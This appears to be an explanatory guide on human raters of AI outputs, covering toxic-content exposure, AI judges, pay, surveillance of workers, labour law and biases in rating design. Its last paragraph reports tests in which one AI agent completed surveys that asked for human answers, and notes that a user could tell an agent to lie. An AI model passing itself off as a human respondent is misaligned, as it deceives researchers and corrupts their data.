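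The team also limited raters' exposure to toxic text. They deliberately added toxic samples to compare the models, but ensured that no more than 30% of all samples scored above 0.5 on Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. They later weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling. The detector often gave high scores to text that people considered harmless, so the share of toxic samples may have been smaller than the scores suggest.

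Contractors decided how long to work on the task and could divide their time between it and tasks without toxic content. They could also opt out entirely, and some did. A short survey reminded them that they had access to the company's wellbeing resources. It appeared after their first 100 ratings, or at the start if they were returning to the task, and then about every two hours and 45 minutes.

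It asked whether the task affected their wellbeing more than similar tasks without negative language. Counting each person's most negative answer, 30.2% said "much more", 32.1% said "a bit more", 26.4% said about the same, and 11.3% said less.

Even with these precautions, more than 60% of raters felt worse at some point than they would have expected to on a comparable task. This figure is based on raters' most negative answers, so it looks worse than a typical session, but people who had opted out could no longer report how they felt. No group worked without the precautions, so the study can't show how much they helped. Its survey is still worth copying because it gives a team the chance to notice distress in time to change the task.

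### Can AI judges take the worst material?

The surest way to protect raters from disturbing material is not to show it to them. A team could have an AI judge rate the most disturbing outputs and leave the rest to people. This is attractive if the judge is accurate enough, but checking its accuracy requires people to read at least some of those outputs.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI judge on this kind of content in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. One language model played users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania and tried to draw harmful replies from nine chatbots. A second model scored how concerning the replies were, and the researchers compared its scores with 488 ratings from 27 clinicians.

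The judge's scores correlated slightly more strongly with an individual clinician's (r = 0.49) than the scores of two clinicians who rated the same reply did with each other (r = 0.41). An r of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is none.

A simple model shows how good that is. Suppose each clinician's rating combines a view that all the clinicians share with some personal noise. Two clinicians correlate at 0.41 if each correlates with the shared view at √0.41 = 0.64. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the clinicians' noise, its own correlation with the shared view is

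0.49 / 0.64 = 0.77

Under the same assumptions, the average of two clinicians' ratings would correlate with the shared view at √(2 × 0.41 / 1.41) = 0.76, so the judge would be about as informative as two clinicians. The judge was Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

This is a strong case for using AI judges to reduce exposure, but it doesn't justify leaving people out. A correlation can be high even if the judge scores every reply two points too leniently, and a team that blocks replies above a threshold would then let through some it should block. The correlation can also be high if the judge scores hundreds of replies well but gets a few badly wrong. The users in this study were also simulated, so the judge could do worse on real conversations.

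The clinicians' shared view might be wrong, and their low agreement makes it an unreliable standard. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that a judge's correlation with people can look artificially high when people are uncertain about their labels. They also cite evidence that AI judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one they were given. A second AI judge is a poor check on this. Two judges from different companies correlated at 0.91 in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, but they may make the same mistakes.

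People can check the AI judge without reading every reply. Suppose it screens 10,000 replies, flags 500 as harmful and passes 9,500. Checking only the flagged replies would reveal false alarms but not the harmful replies it missed, so raters also need to read a random sample of those it passed. If they read 300 of these and find nothing harmful, the team can be about 95% confident that no more than 3/300, or 1%, of the passed replies are harmful. That could still be as many as 95 replies, and a team that can't accept this has to read a larger sample.

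If raters also check 50 of the flagged replies, they read 350 in total instead of 10,000. The team should shuffle the two sets together, so that only about one in seven replies is flagged, and hide the judge's verdicts so that raters can't simply copy them.

If a team hands most of its rating to an AI judge and sends people only the cases that are difficult for the judge, each rater might read fewer replies but meet more disturbing ones per hour. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining human work less visible and divert money from the wellbeing of those who still do it. The team should therefore keep breaks, opt-outs and counselling for the few people who check the judge.

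## What pay and working conditions do raters get?

Pay for judging AI outputs ranges from a few cents per task to more than $150 an hour. The advertised rate often overstates what people earn, because it leaves out the time they spend qualifying, reading instructions and waiting for work.

### What an advertised hour really pays

Crowdwork platforms usually pay by the task, so raters earn less per hour when a task is slow. Dawn quotes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five data-labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. To make $8 an hour, she would have to finish 32 tasks an hour at 25 cents each, or 160 at 5 cents each.

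A team that pays by the hour takes on that cost itself but needs a way to check the hours. A contract can go further and guarantee a fee or a number of hours, but many contracts for AI work don't. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Outlier, a large platform owned by the US company Scale AI, classes its workers as independent contractors and pays them by the task. Independent contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay.

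Suppose a team pays £9 for a task that it advertises as one hour. Before starting, each rater spends 20 minutes on an unpaid screening test and the instructions. The real wage is

£9 / (80/60 hours) = £6.75 an hour

If the team also rejects one submission in ten without paying, the average falls to about £6.08. Paying by the task rewards fast raters more than careful ones. Someone who needs 90 minutes for the main task, perhaps because they read every reply twice, earns £4.91 an hour even if the team accepts their work.

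The team could restore the advertised rate by paying £12 for the task and not rejecting honest work. It should also consider paying people who fail the screening test. If 300 people each spend five minutes on a test for 100 places, the 200 who miss out work a total of almost 17 hours without pay. Paying them £9 an hour would cost £150.

Unpaid time has been a problem in crowdwork for years. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used records of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers to estimate a median wage of about $2 an hour. The estimate depended partly on how they counted the time workers spent searching for tasks, starting tasks they never submitted, and doing work that requesters rejected. The figure is too old to describe today's platforms, but wage estimates still depend on how researchers count unpaid time.

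### Whose minimum wage?

Research teams often cite the NeurIPS conference's code of ethics or the pay rules of the crowdwork platform Prolific. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, also publishes guidance on data enrichment. These three sources set quite different minimums for pay.

| Standard | Lowest acceptable pay | Whose country sets it |
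|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS code of ethics | Legal minimum wage | The data collector's |
| Prolific, in 2025 | £6 ($8) an hour, with £9 ($12) recommended | Neither: one floor for everyone |
| Partnership on AI | More than a living wage, which covers basic needs | The rater's |

A team can meet one of these standards and break another. The UK minimum wage for people aged 21 and over has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026, so a British team that paid Prolific's recommended £9 would break the NeurIPS rule even before counting unpaid time. With the 20 unpaid minutes in the example, the team would have to pay £16.95 an hour to comply. The NeurIPS rule is also ambiguous for American teams, because the federal minimum is $7.25 an hour and California's is more than $16.

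The main argument for basing pay on rates in the researcher's country is that the work is worth the same to the team wherever the rater lives. Paying local rates lets a rich university save money by sending its dullest or most upsetting items to poor countries, which is hard to reconcile with the Belmont principle of justice. Legal minimum wages in those countries may also be too low to live on.

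The argument for basing pay on the rater's country is that the same sum buys much more in Nairobi than in Zurich. A local living wage can be decent pay, and a team with a fixed budget could then afford more raters, which would make its estimates more precise. But this argument supports basing pay on living costs, not on the lowest wage local raters will accept. A sensible compromise is to pay the higher of the minimum wage where the team works and the living wage where the rater works.

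Differences in pay can also confuse comparisons between countries. If British raters earn three times as much as Kenyan raters and flag more replies, the team can't tell whether nationality or pay made the difference. Equal pay in dollars doesn't fully solve this, since the same amount may matter much more to one group.

Ethics boards sometimes worry about the opposite problem, that generous pay is an undue inducement. *The Belmont Report* warns against using excessive rewards to win people's agreement. The concern makes sense when money tempts someone to ignore a serious risk. In *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, Halpern, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) offered patients up to $500 to join two real clinical trials and found no evidence that the money made them disregard the risks.

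The worry that high pay leads raters to ignore risks seems misplaced for harmless tasks, which carry little risk. For distressing tasks, a large bonus for finishing is more troubling than a high hourly rate, because people who stop early lose it. High pay might also tempt people to lie about their age or expertise to qualify, which would spoil any analysis of who the raters are. Checking those claims is better than paying everyone less.

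### The median worker and the $150 expert

The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and held 15 in-depth interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which the two groups convert to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

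Two-thirds of the raters surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours but waits unpaid for another eight averages $11.76 an hour.

These figures may make conditions look worse than they are, because a union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad and unhappy workers may be more likely to answer its questions. The sample is also small, the respondents reported their own pay and hours, and data work includes more than judging AI outputs. The annual figure is the product of two medians and assumes 52 weeks of work. A survey of Americans can't by itself establish the organizers' conclusion that American conditions resemble those in poorer countries. The survey is better evidence that unpaid waiting is a problem than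 of how common it is.

Experts can earn far more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists who train and evaluate AI models through platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. An expert paid $150 an hour would earn the union survey's median weekly pay in about three hours. But Bianet calls the work precarious and even the most qualified workers expendable.

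Pay can vary enormously within one company. Dawn reported in October 2025 that Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier was advertising expert work at $30 to $50 an hour, while Remotasks, another subsidiary, paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours. Some of the workers suing Scale AI allege that it failed to pay them or reported them as contractors when they were employees. The company said its pay bands are clear and its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates. That is hard to reconcile with one cent for hours of work, unless the reported tasks were exceptional or the company counts hours differently from its workers.

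### Does better pay buy better ratings?

The best-known experiments on pay predate modern chatbots, and their results are mixed. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, varied what they paid people on Mechanical Turk to sort images and solve word puzzles. People who were paid more did more work, but not better work. They also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than people who were paid less.

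Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks, provided the bonus was large enough to notice and extra effort could improve the result. Extra effort probably helps when raters check a chatbot's claims against an encyclopedia, but it probably doesn't help them say which of two poems they prefer once they have read both.

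Ho and colleagues also found signs that workers treat ordinary pay as partly conditional on quality, because they expect requesters to reject very poor work. This may discourage random clicking, but it can distort honest judgements if the team rejects ratings for disagreeing with the majority. A rater who finds a joke about her religion offensive, but expects most others to pass it, then has a financial reason to pass it too, which would raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate. A team can avoid this by excluding careless-looking ratings from the analysis but still paying for them, and refusing payment only for clear fraud.

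Working conditions may matter as much as pay. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. The survey relied on workers' own reports and didn't measure accuracy, though workers are well placed to know when they are guessing.

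### Watching raters at work

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR: two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* reports more than 900,000 freelancers on Outlier, though the complaints represent only five of them.

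noyb's complaints about Scale AI's Outlier platform object to tracking tools on workers' devices, repeated biometric identity checks by the company Persona, and Scale AI's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Other trackers belonged to advertising and social media companies, including LinkedIn.

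Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. Regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November.

Outlier has a separate screen-monitoring tool for some projects. According to a company notice from August, described in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the tool captures the screen about once a minute. The images can include other tabs, notifications and personal content. An automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

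Scale AI told Reuters that workers opt in to this tool and activate it themselves. However, its notice explicitly cites a legitimate business interest, not GDPR consent, as the legal basis. This may be the more honest basis, because workers who refuse can't do paid sessions on those projects, though they can still look for work on others.

Some monitoring protects the ratings as well as the company. A rater who secretly asks a chatbot for the answers defeats the purpose of a human evaluation, so teams have good reason to check for this. It is much less clear why LinkedIn would need data about the work. Research teams that hire through a platform should find out what it collects, because a promise in the team's consent form not to record IP addresses covers only the team's own records.

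### New labour law, mostly not yet in force

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, could help raters with pay and monitoring. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxis, and applies to people who work in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. A rater in Nairobi who works for a French platform would therefore not qualify. The directive defines a platform as a service that organizes paid work at a client's request and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Outlier seems to fit this definition. A university team that only posts a task would normally be the client.

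If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can claim the national minimum wage where there is one. A rater who freely chooses tasks and hours may still count as self-employed.

Other protections cover the self-employed too. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state, or collect personal data while the person isn't working or offering to work. They also may not identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's. Checking a selfie against the worker's own identity card is arguably different, so the rule might not stop all the checks noyb complains about.

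The directive also entitles workers to written reasons when an automated system makes or supports a decision to refuse payment. This would help a rater whose work was rejected by an algorithm, but it may not help if a researcher rejected the work by hand.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published draft legislation. Workers generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so most European raters must wait for national laws. The GDPR already applies everywhere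 in the EU, so noyb's complaints are a more immediate test. The penalties can be large. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August for dismissing drivers through automated systems (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions agree labour standards, adopted a global treaty on decent work in the platform economy on 12 June 2026. Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work* gives the vote as 406 to 8, and the law firm Littler reports that the United States voted against it. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty covers.

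The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries that ratify it to ensure that all platform workers receive the pay they are due in full and on time, and can ask for a review when an automated decision withholds it. It guarantees a minimum wage only to employees, but governments must consider extending this to the self-employed. The treaty takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it can't be in force before June 2027.

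Even then, the treaty may not settle the problem of unpaid waiting. Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, acknowledges that it doesn't directly address the problem, but argues that older ILO conventions already require pay for time at an employer's disposal. This is a union lawyer's reading, and it is strongest for employees. It is harder to apply to a rater who refreshes a page at home, free to leave but unable to earn. The ILO had planned an accompanying recommendation with more detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time to finish it, according to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the social and solidarity economy.

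## How does the design of a study bias its ratings?

Even raters who are well paid and well informed can give misleading ratings if the study pushes them towards certain answers. This design bias matters most when it favours one AI system over another. Strict instructions may double the number of replies that raters flag as unsafe, but if they do so for every chatbot, the ranking will probably stay the same. The ranking can be wrong, however, if one chatbot's replies always come first or are labelled with a famous name.

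Researchers can protect comparisons between systems by randomising the order of replies and items and by hiding which system produced each reply (blinding). These steps cannot establish whether a chatbot's true unsafe rate is 5% or 10%, because every rater still reads the same instructions, which may bias all the ratings in the same direction.

### Examples that raters copy

Most instructions include examples, since a definition of "unsafe" rarely settles the hard cases. Raters may then look for replies that resemble the examples and forget the definition. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) called this "instruction bias" in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, a study of 14 datasets for testing language understanding. The examples often followed recognizable patterns, which crowdworkers reproduced in the data they wrote. An AI model could score well by learning these patterns, and so look better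 than it was.

Those crowdworkers were writing, so the study is only indirect evidence about rating. But the chatbot team could easily have the same problem. If all its examples of unsafe replies contain swearing, raters may pass a polite reply that explains how to stalk someone.

It is better to choose examples that break the obvious pattern, such as a polite reply that is unsafe and a rude one that is harmless, than to leave examples out. A crowdworker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) described requesters who gave too little guidance and then rejected the work. The team can also give half the raters a different set of examples. If the two halves report different unsafe rates, the examples are affecting the result.

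### Which reply comes first

People who compare two replies may favour the first, perhaps because it sets the standard for the second. Suppose chatbot A's replies truly win 50% of comparisons, and the first position adds 8 percentage points. A scores 58% if its replies always come first and 42% if they always come second. A team that uses each order half the time gets the right answer from the average, and half the difference gives the size of the bias:

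(58% + 42%) / 2 = 50%

(58% − 42%) / 2 = 8 points

The average is exactly right here because the two chatbots are equally good. It can be wrong when one is better, for example if position alone decides some pairs and quality decides the rest. Position decides a pair when raters can't choose or aren't reading, and click on the first reply.

| A's true win rate | Pairs decided by position | A's score when first | A's score when second | Average |
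|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 83.2% | 67.2% | 75.2% |
| 80% | 40% | 88% | 48% | 68% |

Position bias moves the average towards 50%, so a clear winner looks less clear. The team can correct for this if the assumption holds. In the last row, the two scores differ by 40 points, so position decided 40% of pairs. Quality decided the other 60%, and A won 48 of those 60 points, or 80%.

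The order in which two texts appear can decide which one an AI judge chooses. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, were less affected by position. They chose whichever reply came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%.

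The recent evidence about people is weaker, partly because some studies don't separate the effect of position from that of quality. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people picked the first option 38.2% of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 20.9% of the time on other multiple-choice questions. The paper treats this as a sign of position bias, but the correct answer always came first on GPQA Diamond, so 38.2% is also the share of questions that people got right. The other questions had their options in random order, and people chose the first option slightly less often than the 25% expected by chance.

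In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion, the right answer came second in most of the cases human raters saw, so the paper rightly warns against reading their choices as position bias. In a small study, randomizing the order of each pair can produce such an imbalance by chance. It is safer to put each system first in exactly half the pairs.

The order of items also affects ratings. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several very subjective texts, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

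The Estonian team showed each rater the items in a different random order, which may explain some of the raters' disagreement. Using different orders is still better, because a shared order shifts everyone's scores in the same direction and may make agreement look better than it should. When the orders differ, the error varies between raters, and more ratings can average it out.

### The wording and range of the question

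Survey researchers have long known that small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements. Someone may be equally reluctant to say yes to either question, even though the two words sound like opposites. A safety team faces the same problem when it chooses between "Should the company block this reply?" and "Is this reply acceptable?" Answers about opinions are more sensitive to wording than answers about facts, so a preference study is probably at greater risk than a fact check.

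The layout of questions can affect ratings as much as their wording. *Annotation Sensitivity* describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. With both questions on one screen, raters found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. With one order of the questions, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. The 6-point gap in offensive language is larger than many differences between AI systems.

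People also infer what is normal from the range of a scale. In a German survey published by Schwarz and colleagues in 1985, 16% of people reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when that was the top category, compared with 38% when the scale started at two and a half hours. Similarly, an insulting reply may look trivial on a scale that ends at "could cause mass deaths" and serious on one that ends at "very rude".

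Every scale influences the ratings, so the team should describe each point with an example and use the same scale for every system. It should avoid comparing its unsafe rate with one from a study that asked a different question. If the absolute rate matters, the team can randomly split the raters into two halves, give each half a different reasonable wording of the question, and report both results.

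### Tired raters

Tired raters may give whichever answer is easiest, as the long runs of identical sentiment labels described earlier suggest. Upsetting work may tire people sooner. One participant in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* would normally "just keep going", but had to leave the computer roughly every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech. Another said that their labels could depend on their mood that day.

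Rater fatigue distorts a comparison between two systems if it affects one system's ratings more than the other's. Suppose chatbots A and B each give unsafe replies 20% of the time, and tired raters miss a quarter of these. If raters judge all of A's replies before B's and tire halfway through, A's measured rate is 20% and B's is 15%. Shuffling the replies makes the comparison fair, but both measured rates are then 17.5%, which is still below the true 20%.

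Shorter sessions are the obvious remedy, and the team can test whether its sessions are too long by repeating a few early items near the end. If raters often pass replies they flagged an hour earlier, the session is probably too long. They may also have changed their minds about what "unsafe" means, which a break wouldn't fix.

### Long and confident replies

Checking a reply for errors takes effort, so raters may trust one that sounds sure of itself. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by having language models write more and less assertive replies. They compared crowdworkers' ratings with their own checks and found that crowdworkers were worse at spotting factual errors in the assertive replies. The models are now old, but the finding is about how people read, and newer models' errors may be harder to spot.

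Blinding doesn't stop a confident tone from swaying raters, because the tone is in the text they read. Researchers can instead measure accuracy separately from preference. One group of raters could check individual claims against a source, without seeing the fluent paragraph the claims came from, while another group says which reply it prefers.

Length is harder to deal with because a longer reply may be better. *PRIMEAPE* compared how often AI judges and people favoured the longer of two replies. The rates were almost the same when the replies were of similar length, but when one reply was at least twice as long as the other, AI judges favoured the longer one by 9.1 points more than people did. In Hindi, human raters favoured longer replies especially often, so the gap reversed to −2.8 points.

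People may share an AI judge's length bias, so comparing the judge with them is a risky way to measure it. The comparison can't show whether the Hindi raters liked length itself or the extra information. To test this, a team could show some raters a short reply and others a padded version of it. An easier check is to look only at pairs of replies of similar length. If a chatbot wins 60% of all comparisons but only 50% of these, its advantage comes from length or from whatever the extra words contain.

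### Labels and reputations

People often rate the same work lower if they think an AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people saw identical paintings labelled as human or AI work. They liked the "AI" paintings less and found them less beautiful, novel and meaningful. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that AI labels also lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects.

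Many of these experiments use only human-made work, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out. They can measure the effect of a label, but they can't compare it with the effect of who really made the work. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used both human and AI writing, and asked people which of two passages better captured a literary style. They chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the researchers had swapped them.

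As with position, if the labels help and hurt equally, the average of about 55% suggests that people slightly preferred the AI's writing and that the label moved their choices by about 7 points in either direction. Readers who saw only the correct labels would have concluded the opposite. AI judges were even more sensitive to labels, choosing the AI passage 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones.

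Labels don't always have a clear effect on ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average of 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named an AI, and 4.37 when there was no label. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the study had only about 250 readers in three groups, so it doesn't show that labels have no effect on fiction ratings. The data are compatible with anything from a small bonus for the AI label to a penalty of roughly 0.6 points.

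A model's reputation can have the same effect as a label. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to work with one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An introductory page either described the model correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same company, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Everyone then used their model to produce an image, a job-application message and some funny acronyms.

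Before starting, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among people whose model had been undersold. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it, even though the oversold group had weaker models on average. An AI judge's scores of people's finished work depended on the model they actually used, not on its description.

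In a study by Morabito and colleagues, participants rated a model they thought they could identify. The researchers warn that the preference data behind public leaderboards may measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves. That warning is too strong for leaderboards that hide the names until after the vote, because blinding keeps voters from knowing which model they are rating.

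Hiding the systems' names from raters takes little effort and is easy to justify, even though it is a form of concealment. The team should also remove phrases in which a chatbot names itself. Raters may still guess from the style, and a hint that some texts come from an AI can be enough to make them suspicious. In one experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people, an AI label reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing. Asking raters at the end which system they thought wrote each reply shows how well the blinding worked.

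### Raters who see an AI's answer first

Some teams save effort by having an AI suggest a rating for people to confirm or correct. This can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main task, workers chose which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 quotes from New York conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people judged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

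Without suggestions, raters chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When they saw GPT-4's choices first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Raters also took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human answers. Its labels were the same both times, but its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 against the unassisted answers and 0.79 against the assisted ones. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotes in the unassisted answers to 19 in the assisted ones, enough to change what an analyst would conclude about why people got vaccinated.

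The experiment doesn't prove that the assisted answers were worse, because the suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had missed. But the assisted answers are useless for evaluating GPT-4, because GPT-4 helped write them. They would also mislead a team that relied on inter-rater agreement, since the share of GPT-4's themes that all five raters chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted those themes in advance.

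Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with correct answers so they could tell good corrections from bad ones. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them to decide whether each figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

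Participants could undercorrect, by accepting a wrong suggestion, or overcorrect, by rejecting a right one. The researchers randomly varied three features of the task and measured performance on the last seven tables.

| What varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Raters who rejected a figure did or didn't have to enter the correct one | Having to enter it led to fewer corrections, more undercorrection and less overcorrection |
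| The first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No clear effect |
| The most accurate 10% of raters did or didn't get a £0.75 bonus | No clear effect |

The first result suggests that people avoid the answer that requires more work. This didn't make them less accurate overall, because the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% for those who had to enter the correct figure and 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Similar overall accuracy is no reassurance to a safety team that cares more about missing an unsafe reply than about flagging a harmless one.

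The lack of an effect from the first three suggestions is encouraging, because it suggests that people don't lose trust in an AI after a few early mistakes or become careless after a few early successes. But the task had only ten tables, and longer exposure to an AI that is nearly always right might have a different effect. The bonus may have been too small, or too hard to win, to matter.

Attitudes to AI had a clearer effect. The researchers surveyed people about AI and automation a week before the task, and 1,230 of them went on to do the rating. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of the wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more of the correct ones but were more accurate overall. People who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI.

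This doesn't mean that a team should hire sceptics. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything only 43%. With an AI that is right nine times out of ten, the same scepticism might cause more errors than it prevents. The study also didn't randomly assign attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their performance.

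Raters also caught some errors much more often than others. They corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted. Human reviewers may therefore catch simple slips but miss errors that come from misapplying the rules, which is a concern when people are used to check an AI judge.

Every rater in *Bias in the Loop* saw suggestions, so the study can't show how much the suggestions changed the answers. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of that effect. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create extra work for the person judging it. The simplest protection against anchoring is to have raters give their own verdict before they see the AI's.

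### Why grading alone isn't enough

Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, agrees that grading first prevents anchoring but thinks it creates a different problem. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that people are bad at reducing a long, complex reply to a single number without help, because they overlook details, get tired and interpret the criteria differently. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* adds that people also revise their criteria as they grade, sometimes because of the replies they see, so the same careful expert might give one reply different scores on different days.

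Dietz proposes that people decide what matters and an AI searches for it. Suppose several systems write reports on the effects of rising demand for avocados. An expert reads some of the reports and notes that a good answer should mention organized crime in Mexico. An AI turns the note into a precise question, which the expert can edit, and then checks every report for an answer. Dietz calls the information being checked for a "nugget", and the expert marks each nugget as something a report must have, should have or should avoid.

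Having an AI look for nuggets, or listed facts, in an output helps raters without telling them what to think, and anyone who doubts a score can see which nuggets produced it. This method suits factual reports better than jokes or comforting words, whose quality doesn't depend on a list of facts. The AI can also make mistakes, so people still have to check some of its matches.

The expert could still favour a preferred system, so Dietz recommends showing the reports in random order and hiding the systems' names. A later step seems riskier, because the tool lets experts compare the resulting ranking with their own impression and adjust the weights. That can reveal a bad nugget, but it also lets someone adjust the weights until the expected system wins. A team could avoid this by fixing the weights on one set of reports and ranking the systems on another. Dietz presents the tool as a prototype,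 and whether it produces better judgements than ordinary grading is still untested.

### Raters who secretly use AI

Even if a team hides its AI judge's verdicts from raters, the raters may ask a chatbot for the answers. The supposedly human ratings then resemble an AI judge's, and comparing the two will make the judge look better than it is.

How often participants use AI to answer surveys depends heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people surveys about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded copying and pasting, and asked people at the end whether they had used AI. In the basic five-minute survey, these signs pointed to AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, so requiring a high approval rate does little to prevent AI use.

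These figures are estimates, because nobody knows who used AI. They also concern written answers, whereas a rater who only clicks on the better of two replies leaves no text to inspect. That rater may also have less reason to use a chatbot, since the task is quick, though a rater who has to compare two long medical reports has much more reason to use one.

Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use it, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were then low-quality, such as "yes" to an open question. People who don't want to do the task may find another way to avoid it.

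Asking for human answers may work better on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three AI agents that can fill in web forms. Google's Gemini refused every time. When the survey asked for human answers, Anthropic's Claude also refused all 30 times, and Perplexity's agent completed the survey 7 times out of 30. These products change quickly, and a determined user could tell an agent to lie.

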